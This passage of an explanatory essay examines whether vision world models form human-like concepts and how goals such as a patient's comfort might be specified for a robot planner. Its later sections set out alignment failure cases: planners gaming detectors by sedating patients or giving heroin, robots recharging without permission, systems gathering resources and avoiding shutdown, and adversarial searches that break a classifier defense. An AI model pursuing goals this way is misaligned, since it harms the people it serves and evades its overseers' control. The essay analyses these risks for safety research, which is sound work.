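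LeCun also argues from quantity. All the public text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take one person 400,000 years to read. A child's two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, each carrying roughly a byte per second, so by the age of four the child has also received about 10¹⁴ bytes. (Leiphone reports 60,000 waking hours, which is more than four years contain, but 16,000 hours produces the total.) This is a good answer to anyone who thinks text contains all the data worth having, but a weaker argument about concepts, because most of those bytes repeat the ones just before them and people have been talking to the child throughout.

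Some theory supports the preference for latents. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that restore the original input with networks that learn to give similar representations to two altered versions of it. It solves both cases exactly for linear networks, using data made of important features plus irrelevant noise. Reconstruction is preferable when the noise is weak, but when it is strong, matching representations is preferable because the alterations don't have to be chosen as carefully.

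Training without human labels needs alterations that vary whatever the network should ignore. If that is fog, the amount of fog has to differ between the two versions of an image. With labels, enough examples make up for badly chosen alterations, but Van Assel and colleagues prove that without labels they do not. V-JEPA 2 hides blocks of video instead of adding fog, so the proof applies to it only loosely. Still, choosing the alterations means deciding what the network should ignore, so even training without labels depends on human judgement.

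In a small experiment with simulated agents, *Contrastive World Models* (2026) replaced pixel reconstruction with matching the agent's predicted state to features of what it observed next. The new agent did as well as Dreamer, which reconstructs images, in plain scenes and much better in scenes with distracting objects or natural video backgrounds.

### What latent prediction leaves out

The same freedom also lets a network lose information that matters. The safeguard against collapse described in the first section stops the encoder from giving every clip the same numbers, but it doesn't prevent partial collapse, in which the network keeps whatever is slow and easy to predict and loses the rest. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (Scardecchia and Yang, 2026) collects examples from other researchers' models. Some lost the texture of the background, one lost the orientation of a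 robot's gripper in long predictions, and another lost the arrangement of foreground objects when the background stood still. In *Frozen Flows Forget*, a model retrained only on latent prediction lost the object a robot was carrying, which reappeared only in the basket.

Xie and Alanwar found that information can also disappear between the encoder and the predictor. In the middle-sized V-JEPA 2, the prediction favoured the moving ball's presence in 92% of scenes just after it was hidden, but in none a quarter of a second later, when only a faint trace remained. Yet a probe on the encoder could still tell what was in a closed box for the whole 3.5 seconds that followed. The network had a readable concept of the hidden ball, but its predictor hardly used it. When the researchers also hid 90% of the rest of the picture, as in the model's original training, the prediction kept the ball for about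 1.1 seconds. Perhaps the predictor fills a gap from visible neighbours when it can, and uses earlier frames only when it can't.

A little more training changed this. After 3,000 further steps on simulated clips of balls going into boxes that later opened, the predictor kept the ball in 100% of scenes, up from 5%. What the researchers hid during training also mattered. When they used natural video and hid a block from some moment until the end of the clip, the model mostly learned that a hidden object stays where it was last seen, even if it had been moving. People, by contrast, expect a ball that rolls behind a wall to keep rolling.

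The training on boxes also raised the model's IntPhys score from 84.2% to 93.3%, but practice clips without boxes raised it too. A builder couldn't have told from the score alone which training had taught the model about containers.

### Keeping both

Training a model to generate pixels has advantages. Nobody has to decide beforehand which details it can ignore, and people can look at its predictions, whereas they need a probe to interpret latent predictions. Scardecchia and Yang point out that a vision-language model can also judge from predicted frames whether a robot would succeed at its task. World Labs reports that its generator Atlas performs better with more training compute, and expects this to continue. In the tests of intuitive physics, more physical information could be read from some generators' internal states than from their videos, so a model trained to generate pixels may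 still learn useful concepts.

Scardecchia and Yang tested whether a network can have the advantages of both. In their made-up world, each observation is a list of 102 numbers. For two of them, the next value is the current value plus the agent's action. The other 100 are fresh noise at every step.

- A network trained to reconstruct the list spends nearly all its effort on noise. It recovers the two meaningful numbers only if its representation is almost as long as the observation.
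- A network trained to tell the true next moment from false ones keeps the two numbers and little else.
- A network trained on both tasks at once, with a representation of 100 numbers, reconstructs nearly as well as the first. Its error in predicting the next representation is almost 50 times lower than the first network's.

They then applied the idea to real video of robot arms, adding such a task to the network that compresses frames for a generator and giving the decoder an earlier frame to work from. With the same amount of training, errors in unfamiliar scenes and long predictions fell by 15 to 24%. Training the compressor to predict future representations helped, while training it to predict future pixels barely did. LeCun therefore seems right about what pixel error neglects, but a system can correct for this and still generate images.

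### Sensors and a body

The clearest experiment on the effect of training images is in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, by Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025). They trained three copies of the image network DINOv3 from scratch, each on 10 million unlabeled images. One copy was given photographs taken by people, another satellite images, and the third microscope images of cells. They then measured how well each network's representations predicted the brain activity of people looking at ordinary photographs.

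All three networks did better after training than before, so the satellite and cell networks had learned something that brains also represent, mainly features that early visual areas respond to. The network trained on human photographs did best in nearly every region and on all three of the study's measures. This supports the objection that networks share human concepts partly because people choose the pictures. The test was somewhat unfair to the other two networks, since neither had been trained on ordinary photographs. A company building a radar system would learn more by asking people who read radar to judge radar images.

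Training on everyday pictures is not enough by itself, though. Networks trained on Ecoset, an image collection built to reflect the things that matter in people's surroundings, had severe difficulty matching human similarity judgements.

Even with a suitable camera, some properties are harder to learn than others. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* tested how well position and velocity could be predicted from the representations of models trained on simple physical systems. Errors were 0 to 7% for position and 3 to 22% for velocity, where 100% means the representation is no help. One image shows where a pole is, but estimating its speed requires comparing several. Models that received the physical values directly did much better on velocity than models that received pixels.

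Training a network on actions can lead it to represent things that it would not learn to represent by watching. One task that Scardecchia and Yang tried was to infer a robot's action from the video frames before and after it. This requires representing whatever the robot's actions change, such as the gripper and the block it moves, but not passing clouds. Weight is harder to learn from video, because two logs can look the same when one is rotten and half as heavy. A robot that never lifts either log has no basis for distinguishing them until one breaks.

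### What the reward needs

For an agent trained only by reward, there is a simple rule for which distinctions it can lose. Write Q(s, a) for the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in situation s. If

Q(s, a) = Q(s′, a) for every action a

then the agent can represent s and s′ identically and lose nothing. Take a felling robot that earns €30 per tree. Whether a tree holds a bird's nest makes no difference to its reward, so it can ignore nests. If the owner adds a fine of €500 per destroyed nest and one tree in fifty has one, ignoring nests costs €10 per tree, and a representation of nests starts to pay. It will be a representation of the nests that lead to fines. If inspectors count only nests they can see from the ground, the concept may stop there.

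Reward on a demanding task can produce quite general concepts. AlphaZero learned what chess pieces are worth, although its only reward was the result of the game. But success at a task is weak evidence of a good world model. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* found that agents could earn high reward with models that predicted poorly, so a robot may drive well without representing much of the woods around it.

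*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues that researchers should judge latent models by whether their predictions preserve what planning and control need. This is sensible for a product with a fixed job. But the choice of tasks then limits which concepts the model learns, and researchers won't write tasks for concerns they overlooked.

### Eight categories did better than a thousand

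Labels are the most direct way to give a network human categories. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained hundreds of image networks from scratch on about a million ImageNet photographs, changing only the number of categories. They found that coarser labels made the networks' representations more similar to those of humans, contrary to the usual assumption that finer labels teach more.

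1. Take an existing network and find the direction along which its representations of the photographs vary most.
2. Split the photographs at the midpoint of that direction into two halves.
3. Do the same with the next direction, and the next. Three splits give eight categories, each with roughly 100,000 to 200,000 very varied pictures.
4. Train a new network, which starts from random numbers, to say which category each photograph belongs to.

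When the existing network was CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, the first direction separated natural things from manufactured ones, and the second separated big cats from fruit on branches. The label carries at most 3 bits of information per photograph, compared with about 10 bits for a label chosen from the usual 1,000 categories.

Mehta and Bonner compared the networks with the THINGS human similarity judgements. The eight-category network, an old and simple design, matched people better than the same design trained on 1,000 categories, and was closer to them on 82% of the 1,854 objects. It also beat every ready-made model tested, including CLIP and DINOv3, which learned from far more data. Networks trained with coarse labels on only 10,000 photographs also matched people better than the 1,000-category network trained on the full million.

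One likely reason a system's concepts differ from ours is that standard training penalises mistaking a terrier for a spaniel as heavily as mistaking it for a teapot. That penalty doesn't require the system to represent dogs as similar to each other, but people group animals with animals before they think about breeds.

Training labels have to follow meaning to bring a network's concepts closer to ours. When Mehta and Bonner grouped the photographs by raw pixel values, networks trained on those groups matched brain recordings less well than untrained networks. Eight handwritten categories, which combined natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor, did nearly as well as categories from CLIP and better than 1,000 categories. Labels from DINOv3, which learned without words, also did better than the 1,000 categories when there were at least eight labels. The DINOv3 result matters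 most for systems trained on perception, because it suggests that a network trained without text already contains broad groupings worth strengthening.

The finding is limited because most pairs of THINGS objects belong to different broad kinds, so the score depends mainly on getting the broad kinds right. Training on eight categories didn't require the network to tell oak from hornbeam, and Mehta and Bonner agree that fine-grained recognition needs more training. They also didn't test whether the lead over CLIP and DINOv3 was statistically significant.

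### Correcting a trained network with human judgements

Developers can also correct a network after training. But the THINGS judgements cover only a few thousand images, as Lampinen and Greff (2025) explain in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*. A large network trained directly on these judgements soon overfits and forgets much of what it could do.

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) used a teacher network to train others to match human judgements. They froze SigLIP, a large network trained on images and text, and fitted a small linear adjustment to people's odd-one-out choices in the THINGS dataset. The adjusted teacher agreed with 61.7% of people's choices on new triplets, where the ceiling is about 67%. The researchers then used it to assign a probability to each possible choice in 10 million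 triplets of ImageNet photographs, which preserved how close each decision was, and trained several other networks to reproduce these probabilities.

To measure the effect, they collected new human judgements at three levels. The table gives the share of choices on which the networks agreed with the majority of people, as a range from the worst network to the best.

| Kind of triplet | Before (%) | After (%) | Agreement among people (%) |
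|---|---|---|---|
| Broad kinds (fox, cat, starfish) | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 | 61.9 |
| Fine distinctions within a kind | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 | 65.9 |
| Two of one category, one of another | 70.4–93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

The networks can score higher than the rate at which people agree with each other because they are scored against the majority answer, which is steadier than any one person's. The gains were by far the largest on broad categories, and the best network gained nothing on fine distinctions. Before the correction, most networks picked the cat as the odd one out from a fox, a cat and a starfish because of the cat's background and texture, and an image classifier placed lizards close to plants and fruit. Afterwards, the lizards moved next to other animals. The corrected networks were also more uncertain on the triplets that took people longer.

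The correction also helped with ordinary tasks. When a classifier had to learn new categories from a single labelled picture each, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset, including a 2.7-fold rise for DINOv2 on breeds of pets. Accuracy improved for every network when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures. It also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them.

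The natural abstraction hypothesis would predict that human groupings suit the world well. These gains could support that prediction, but they could also arise because the test datasets used human categories, which were bound to favour human groupings. Either way, the gains are useful to a company that wants its robot to apply what it learns about one oak to another. These results all come from still images, although human judgements about social clips later brought similar gains to V-JEPA 2. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that the judgements they used ignore context and may differ between cultures, and that people's judgements contain flaws we would not want models to copy.

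### When words come in

Captions give a network more information per picture about how people categorize things than coarse labels do. A network that learns to pick the right caption for a picture out of 1,024 can gain up to 10 bits from each picture. This information is about whatever people thought worth writing down, which includes "a man felling a tree" but seldom "the trunk is solid".

The effect of text on a system's concepts depends on when it is introduced in training. If builders freeze a video encoder and train only a connection to a language model, the encoder's representation doesn't change. The language model can name the distinctions in that representation, but it can't recover a detail the encoder dropped, such as a dead branch. If builders let the text training change the encoder, some of its groupings will move towards those in the captions. If text is included from the start,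 as with CLIP or Atlas, nobody can tell afterwards which concepts the system would have formed without it.

For testing the natural abstraction hypothesis, only the encoder in the first arrangement counts as having learned from perception. Text can also influence a network indirectly, through labels derived from CLIP, which was trained on captions, or through learning from the SigLIP teacher. For someone who just needs a robot with a usable concept of a person, the concept's source doesn't matter, except that a concept learned from captions may be less reliable in scenes that people rarely describe.

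Language doesn't guarantee agreement with people either. Of the uncorrected networks that Muttenthaler and colleagues tested, DINOv2, which learned from images alone, was closest to people on broad kinds. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a multimodal language model from 2025, did only about as well as the better vision networks, and worse than all the corrected ones. Measured agreement also depends partly on which layer researchers test. For judgements about geometric shapes, *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found that transformers trained on images with text agreed with people most in their middle layers, so testing only the last layer would underrate them.

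### Whether more data and compute are enough

Scale helps somewhat. In the study by Raugel and colleagues, training raised the average correlation between a network's predictions and brain activity from 0.03 to 0.096 for the smallest network and to 0.107 for one with about 50 times as many parameters. Networks needed the longest training to match the brain areas furthest from the eye's input, including the prefrontal cortex. Across 594 vision models, *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) found a correlation of 0.53 between accuracy at naming objects and similarity to the brain, which leaves nearly three-quarters of the variation in similarity unexplained.

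Results conflict on whether scale improves agreement with behaviour. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) trained over 600 models under controlled conditions and found that agreement with behaviour kept rising with scale, while agreement with neural recordings levelled off. But in the odd-one-out tests on image networks described earlier, network size made almost no difference. The paper on those tests, *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), also found almost no relation between accuracy at naming objects and agreement with people's choices (a correlation of 0.099).

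The findings may conflict partly because of how similarity to the brain is measured. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) notes that very different models get similar brain scores, so the scores may not show which models are more brain-like. Larger models also represent each input with more numbers, which makes them better at predicting almost anything. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes work on language models in which larger models' advantage shrank or reversed once researchers corrected for this.

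On current evidence, more data and compute alone don't close the gap. One reason, from the theory of training without labels, is that extra examples can't tell a network which variations to ignore. In experiments, 3 bits of label per photograph increased agreement with people more than the far larger training sets of CLIP and DINOv3 did. None of these studies tested the largest systems of late 2026, so a much bigger video model could still prove this conclusion wrong. But all three sizes of V-JEPA 2 that Xie and Alanwar compared lost track of a moving ball within a third of a second after it was hidden, and the largest kept track of a hidden stationary ball less often than the middle-sized one did.

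## Stating a goal in the system's own concepts

Suppose a hospital wants a robot that runs on a perception-trained system to keep patients comfortable as they recover from operations. A nurse could type that goal to a language model, but a planner built on a video world model doesn't accept goals in words. It predicts the outcome of each action it could take and picks the one with the best score, so whoever sets the goal has to supply a rule for scoring outcomes. The rule works on the system's representation of the scene, so it can only use distinctions that the representation contains.

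### A picture of the goal

The simplest rule is distance from a picture, which Assran and colleagues used to control robot arms with V-JEPA 2. A person photographs the scene as it should look at the end, and the encoder turns the photograph into a representation z_g. For a movement a, the planner computes

cost(a) = ‖ P(a; s, z) − z_g ‖₁

where z is the representation of the current camera image, s is the position of the arm, and P predicts the representation that the movement would lead to. Planning is a loop:

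1. Draw 800 candidate movements at random.
2. Predict the result of each one and compute its cost.
3. Keep the cheapest candidates and draw the next 800 from around them. Do this ten times.
4. Make the best movement, take a new picture and start again.

The planner took 16 seconds to choose one movement. Assran and colleagues tested it in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data, with ten attempts at each task in each. The table gives its average success rates next to those of Octo, which learned to imitate recorded movements.

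| Task | V-JEPA 2 planner (%) | Octo (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 |
| Carry a cup | 75 | 15 |
| Carry a box | 75 | 70 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80 | 15 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65 | 10 |

A planner that used the video generator Cosmos needed four minutes for each movement and never managed to pick up an object and place it. A system that has never seen a word can move cups fairly well when given a goal image, but people still did some of its planning. For pick-and-place tasks, they gave the robot three pictures in order: the gripper holding the object, the object near its destination, and the finished scene. They also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

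A goal image works much less well when the goal is a patient's comfort. The encoder divides a picture into 256 patches, and the planner tries to minimize the total difference across all of them. If the patient's face fills four patches, it makes up only about 1.6% of the picture. If the goal photograph was taken with the blinds closed, the planner may reduce the total difference more by closing the blinds than by easing her pain. The method works only if the system judges similarity as people do, so that all the outcomes a person would find equally good count as close to the goal image.

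### Five ways to ask for a comfortable patient

| Way of stating the goal | What it captures | What it misses | Where it needs a shared concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal image | Posture and pillow, but also blinds and flowers | Pain that doesn't show, and every other way of being comfortable | The system must treat as similar what people find equally good |
| Hand-written cost | Room at 21 °C, bed raised 30 degrees, pulse between 60 and 90 | Thirst, fear, an itch | Nowhere, if instruments measure every quantity |
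| Detector trained on examples | Faces and movements like those that people labelled comfortable | Cases unlike the examples | The representation must contain the distinction, and the detector must withstand a search |
| Sentence mapped into the representation | Scenes that lie near the words | Details that captions seldom mention | The system must arrange scenes much as language does |
| Feature found inside the system | The system's own grouping, perhaps of calm, still people | The difference between rest and sedation, if the system doesn't make it | The feature must match its name, and the predictor must preserve it |

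The hand-written cost function is the only one the hospital can read and check line by line. It doesn't depend on the system's concepts, but its author has to think of everything that matters. For example, a sedated patient in a warm room would satisfy every term in the table.

Sentences would be the most convenient way to state a goal, but Assran and colleagues leave them to future work. Methods that match pictures to words without captions get broad categories right far more often than specific ones, so "the patient is comfortable" might mean little more than "a person is lying in bed". Training the system with captions would help to the extent that the captions mention comfort.

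Identifying a feature inside the system takes few labels, because the system already groups the scenes that share it. But a planner scores predicted scenes, so the feature must also appear in the system's predictions. V-JEPA 2's encoder still represented a hidden ball that its predictor had lost within a quarter of a second. If comfort disappears from the predictions in the same way, the planner can't use it as a goal.

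### LeCun's costs and guardrails

Yann LeCun wants objectives like these to govern everything an AI system does. In slides for a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) describes a system that uses a world model to search for actions. A task objective scores how well the predicted outcome accomplishes the task, and guardrail objectives enforce safety constraints. According to the university's notice of the lecture (Brown University, 2026), he thinks systems need world models to take safe and meaningful actions. In earlier slides, LeCun (2024) calls for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

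Fine-tuning a language model makes bad behaviour less likely, whereas a guardrail can rule out an action, and engineers can test the guardrail separately. But a guardrail uses the same predicted representation as the task objective. "Move slowly within a metre of a person" needs a speed, a distance and a concept of a person, and only the first two are easy to measure. If engineers add the guardrail to the task objective as a penalty, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh it. If they make it a fixed limit, the planner can go right up to the limit.

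LeCun's 2022 paper on the design adds a built-in cost that acts like innate drives in animals. This module takes in the current or predicted state of the world and outputs one number, the agent's momentary "discomfort". LeCun suggests terms for low battery, excessive force and dangerous heat, and terms that favour curiosity, human company, praise from people and joy in people nearby. Training must never change the module, so that the system's behaviour cannot drift. A second module, the critic, learns to predict what the number will be later.

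One of the two objections Byrnes (2023) makes in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* is that drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity work against human control. A robot penalized for an empty battery does better if it can recharge without anyone's permission, and a capable planner could work that out. He argues that removing those drives wouldn't be enough, because curiosity may be essential for learning, and even a goal as harmless as designing a better solar cell gives a system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

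Byrnes also objects that nobody knows what code to write for the cost terms meant to make the AI kind. LeCun's paper describes them in a few phrases, so Byrnes fills in the most obvious version. People watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is with people, whether they are happy, whether they are praising it, and whether anyone is in pain. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, and engineers freeze it and use it as the cost. Byrnes then describes a world in which the AI straps people to beds and gives them heroin until they thank it deliriously. That world could get close to full marks on every question.

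The network also has to score scenes very different from any that people rated, and the critic has to score plans very different from anything that has happened. The planner searches for whatever scores best, so it tends to find their mistakes. Byrnes imagines an AI that edits films of happy people and discovers that certain textures raise the score enormously. LeCun's design might rule out this trick because it feeds the cost a processed state of the world instead of raw frames. But it would not stop the AI from giving people heroin, which really would produce smiles and thanks.

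Byrnes accepts that a solution must be possible in principle, since most people are kind to others and something in their brains causes it. A reply from the same year, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposes an Altruism Controller module that would keep statistics on how much the kind terms and the self-interested terms contribute to each plan. Saving energy should dominate when a robot plans how to move its arm, for example, but people's happiness should dominate when it plans a day among them. If the self-interested terms contribute unusually much for the context, the controller would make the system plan again at a higher level.

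The reply admits that the controller could fail or that the robot could tamper with it, and fairly adds that no other practical approach comes with a proof of safety either. But the controller has a more basic weakness, which is that it relies on the kind terms to recognise kindness. The heroin plan would get its high score from those same terms, so the controller would class it as altruistic and let it through. The reply also suggests adding modules that judge plans by the standards of ethics, science and psychology. A commenter answered that he would have no idea what code to write even if only one opinionated person's standards counted.

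The problem was still open in 2026. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) says he has ideas for giving an AI goals that are simple or concrete, can be checked immediately, or are tied to people's feelings, but doesn't know how to install a complicated goal described in words. Even for goals tied to feelings, the system must correctly identify whose feelings count. A concept that is too narrow leaves out people, and one that is too broad makes the AI spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. For example, a hospital robot might tend a training dummy while a patient under a blanket waits.

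### A thousand plans

Optimisation pressure makes a small error in a concept matter much more. Suppose the robot considers 1,000 plans for the night, and 50 of them would leave the patient comfortable. The detector accepts all 50 and wrongly accepts 1% of the other 950. On average, 9.5 of the 59.5 accepted plans are wrong, or about one in six. If only one plan in the thousand were good, about ten of the eleven accepted plans would be wrong.

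Those figures apply to a plan drawn at random from the accepted ones, but a planner takes the plan with the highest score. A patient who is awake and well cared for still frowns at her soup and winces when she turns over, so even a good night scores a little below the maximum. A heavily sedated patient does neither. Suppose the 50 good plans have scores spread evenly between 0.80 and 0.95, while ten wrong ones have scores spread evenly between 0.80 and 1.00. The chance that at least one wrong plan beats every good one by scoring above 0.95 is

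1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94

Wrong plans also come first in some of the remaining cases, so the winner is wrong about 95% of the time. The numbers are invented, but the effect arises whenever wrong plans can score higher than right ones. That is likely, because a right plan has to make a real patient comfortable, with untidy results, while a wrong one only has to match the detector.

Searching through more plans makes this worse. If 50 of 5,000 plans are wrongly accepted, at least one of them will almost certainly score above 0.95. V-JEPA 2's planner compares 8,000 candidates for every movement. It searches in rounds, and each new round concentrates on plans similar to those that scored best, including any that scored high by mistake.

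The hospital could instead have the robot choose at random among the accepted plans, which would bring the risk back down to one in six. It could also add a second detector. If the second detector wrongly accepted 1% of plans and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, only about one wrong plan would pass both every ten nights. But two detectors that learned from the same clips would probably both mistake sedation for rest.

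### Agreement that fails under search

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, argue that training an image classifier on labelled pictures teaches it a rule that largely agrees with human judgement but isn't the same. Ordinary test pictures rarely show the difference, but a search easily finds pictures that do, such as the apple that a classifier took for a toaster.

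"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" describes an attempt to close the gap by copying a feature of human sight. The eye moves constantly and sees an object at many levels of sharpness, so the classifier was trained on each picture at four resolutions together, with random noise, shifts and changes of contrast. It also combines predictions from several layers, because a change that fools the last layer often doesn't fool earlier ones. In the standard test, where an attacker may change every colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, it classified about 72% of pictures correctly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and about 48% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred.

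Changing a picture to raise the classifier's score for a category produced an image that people could recognise as that category. Multi-resolution training therefore seemed to have brought the classifier's concepts much closer to ours.

A few months later, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retrained the classifier from the published code and tested it with stronger attacks in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*.

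| Test | CIFAR-10 (% right) | CIFAR-100 (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| Standard attack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| Stronger attack | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The standard attack had missed the fooling pictures because the classifier's randomness and its way of combining layers made good search directions hard to find. The comparison used 100 pictures from each collection, which is enough to show a drop of this size. It didn't cover Fort and Lakshminarayanan's larger versions or the versions also trained on fooling pictures, because nobody had released them. Even so, the evidence that multi-resolution training gives a classifier human concepts is now much weaker, and changes that people can recognise are a poor sign of robustness.

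A search that finds no failure therefore does not prove that none exists. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues checked the strength of the original test by rigging the classifier so that a picture that fooled it always existed close by. The test found one only 60% of the time. A hospital could check its robot's detector in the same way, by planting a known fault and seeing whether its testers find it. Fort found a bug in an earlier version of the evaluation that allowed changes ten times larger than the limit.

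A robot can't set every pixel its camera receives, so it has fewer ways to exploit a detector than someone editing a picture. The more the robot can do, the more ways it has. For example, a robot that only adjusts pillows can hardly produce an extreme scene, but one that also controls the medicine cupboard can.

### When the system's concepts change

A goal can stop working after the system learns something new. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of things and states in a system's model of the world. His example is an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its engineers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no well-defined atoms, and the goal would no longer refer to anything.

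Engineers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the system's inputs, such as a reward signal, because these stay the same when its model of the world changes. De Blanc rejects this approach because people care about changes in the world, and a system that pursues a reward signal may learn to manipulate it.

His alternative is to translate the goal. Suppose an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and has the goal of standing at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc looks for a map φ from the new positions to the old ones, and another map back, that let each model imitate the other as closely as possible. For every action, translating a position into the old model, moving there and translating back should give nearly the same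 result as moving in the new model. What the agent can see should match as well. The new goal is then

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U_old(o)

where φ(o | s) is the probability that the new position s corresponds to the old position o, and U is how good a position is.

A simple search for the best map matched the old ends to the new ends and split the new middle position about equally between the old second and third positions. Since the goal was the right-hand end, that position gets a value of 1 and everywhere else gets 0, as most people would expect. If the goal had been the second position from the left, the same map would have given that position a value of 1 and the middle one about 0.5, although the old goal doesn't determine whether the middle should count.

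De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it would take far too much computing to use on a large model. The method also assumes that the new model resembles the old one. If a video system has one category for calm, still patients and later splits it into resting, sedated and too weak to move, the old goal gives no reason to prefer one of the three.

Diamond is the standard example because it seems easy to define. The entry *Ontology identification problem* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a program whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, which is made of carbon atoms each bound to four others. The LessWrong page *ontology identification* describes a representation in which every atom is a number for its element, 6 for carbon, with a list of the atoms it is bound to. The program can then measure diamond by counting the 6s bound to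 exactly four other 6s. Once the system models matter as protons, neutrons and electrons instead of atoms, its model contains no 6s, so the count is zero however much diamond there is. Engineers could force the system to keep the old representation, but then it could never use nuclear physics.

Assran and colleagues froze the encoder in V-JEPA 2's robot planner, which keeps the meaning of its goals fixed but also prevents its concepts from improving. A hospital whose robot keeps learning could store thousands of scenes and score them with the old and new versions of the model after every update. If the versions disagree on 1.5% of 10,000 scenes, somebody has to look at 150 of them, which is a day's work.

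Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, expects the same trouble with social concepts. People say that Bob manipulated Ahmed if the cause of Ahmed's action traces back to Bob's will and not to Ahmed's own. This treats a person's will as having no causes. A system that models people very well would represent all their choices as effects of circumstances, and honest advice changes those circumstances just as a trick does. An AI might keep a concept of manipulation but plan with a better model that doesn't contain it. Byrnes compares this to a space engineer who sees the moon follow her home at night but ignores that impression when she calculates a flight path.

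Wentworth replied that a general intelligence has to split problems into smaller ones, and that the parts working on them must not hijack one another. He concluded that any such system should contain some natural concept of not manipulating, though he called his own argument frustratingly short of specifics. Byrnes answered that brains don't have separate parts of this kind. For example, someone hurrying to dry a sweater for the evening remembers that they want to wear it, so they don't shrink it in a hot dryer. Neither account gives the hospital a rule it could write down.

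### Which concepts will differ most

Wentworth disagrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where de Blanc wrote his paper, mainly about which concepts an AI would share. In 2022 Yudkowsky described AI thinking as alien on a staggering scale. By 2024 he was distinguishing between kinds of concepts. He would not be surprised to find a recognisable concept of an electron in an AI, because electrons are part of the natural world that any good predictor has to account for. He expected less agreement on concepts of what one can do with things, and least on concepts that depend on the thinker's own make-up, such as "easy to understand". A system for which nothing takes effort may have no such concept. Yudkowsky thinks that human values and willingness to accept correction also depend on the thinker's make-up.

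Wentworth agreed that an AI wouldn't use the concept "easy to understand" as people do. But he thought it might still need the concept to predict people, and engineers could then use it to state a goal. He doubted that accepting correction depends on the thinker's make-up. He would first use a powerful AI for hard science and engineering, where few such concepts come up.

"Comfortable" is a hard case on Yudkowsky's account, because it depends on a body and a mind that the robot lacks. As with "good", a system could probably learn the concept from enough experience of patients without sharing their feelings, much as a vet can tell that a horse is in pain. But learning the concept doesn't ensure that the system's goal would refer to it.

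A thought experiment from the same debate shows why. A system that models the world as quantum fields learns to predict a philosopher's verdicts. It may be modelling the philosopher, or it may be modelling the sound waves in the patch of air where he usually stands. Both methods give the same answers until he leaves the room. After that, the second gives only noise, and a system using it would pursue goals set by that noise. A critic objected that this is only the familiar problem of learning a rule that fails on new cases, which researchers can work on. That may be so, but the same problem could arise in a hospital with a system that doesn't model quantum fields. If nurses in the training clips walk slowly when all is well, a detector of patient comfort may learn to check that no nurse is hurrying. At night, when few nurses are around, it would classify every patient as comfortable.

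Much of the remaining disagreement is about how to aim an AI at a chosen target. Yudkowsky doubts that current methods can do this robustly, even if the AI contains the right concept. Wentworth doesn't expect training to do it either, but he hopes to find the part of a system that searches for plans and connect it directly to a chosen concept. This would be the last of the five ways in the table, applied to a far more capable system.

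### How human-like an AI has to be

In his November 2025 essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that the answer depends on what people ask of the system. He accepts that an AI pursuing a slightly wrong long-term goal with enormous power would create a world that people find worthless. But he thinks nobody should be trying to build such an AI. The aim should be one that follows instructions safely, chiefly because it rejects certain actions, such as deceiving its users or resisting shutdown. Its reasons can be quite unlike ours, as long as it rejects those actions in the dangerous situations it actually meets.

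Carlsmith compares this with image classifiers, which people can fool in ways that would never fool a person but which are still reliable enough for many uses. The fall from 61.8% to 10.9% doesn't contradict him, because it came from a determined search that ordinary users wouldn't do. But the comparison fails if the system itself does such a search. A hospital robot that follows a nurse's instruction to raise the bed, within a fixed range and with no access to medicines, can get by with a rough concept of comfort. If its goal is to maximise comfort over the coming year by any means it can find, it needs a concept that stays accurate when its own planner searches for ways to maximise it.

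Carlsmith concedes that forbidding actions leaves gaps. If a robot also has a long-term goal, it may settle on the closest plan that nobody has forbidden. For example, a robot barred from giving sedatives could keep a patient too tired to complain. Strange motives also make it harder for people to predict what a system will do in a new situation. Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on such systems once they are smarter than people.

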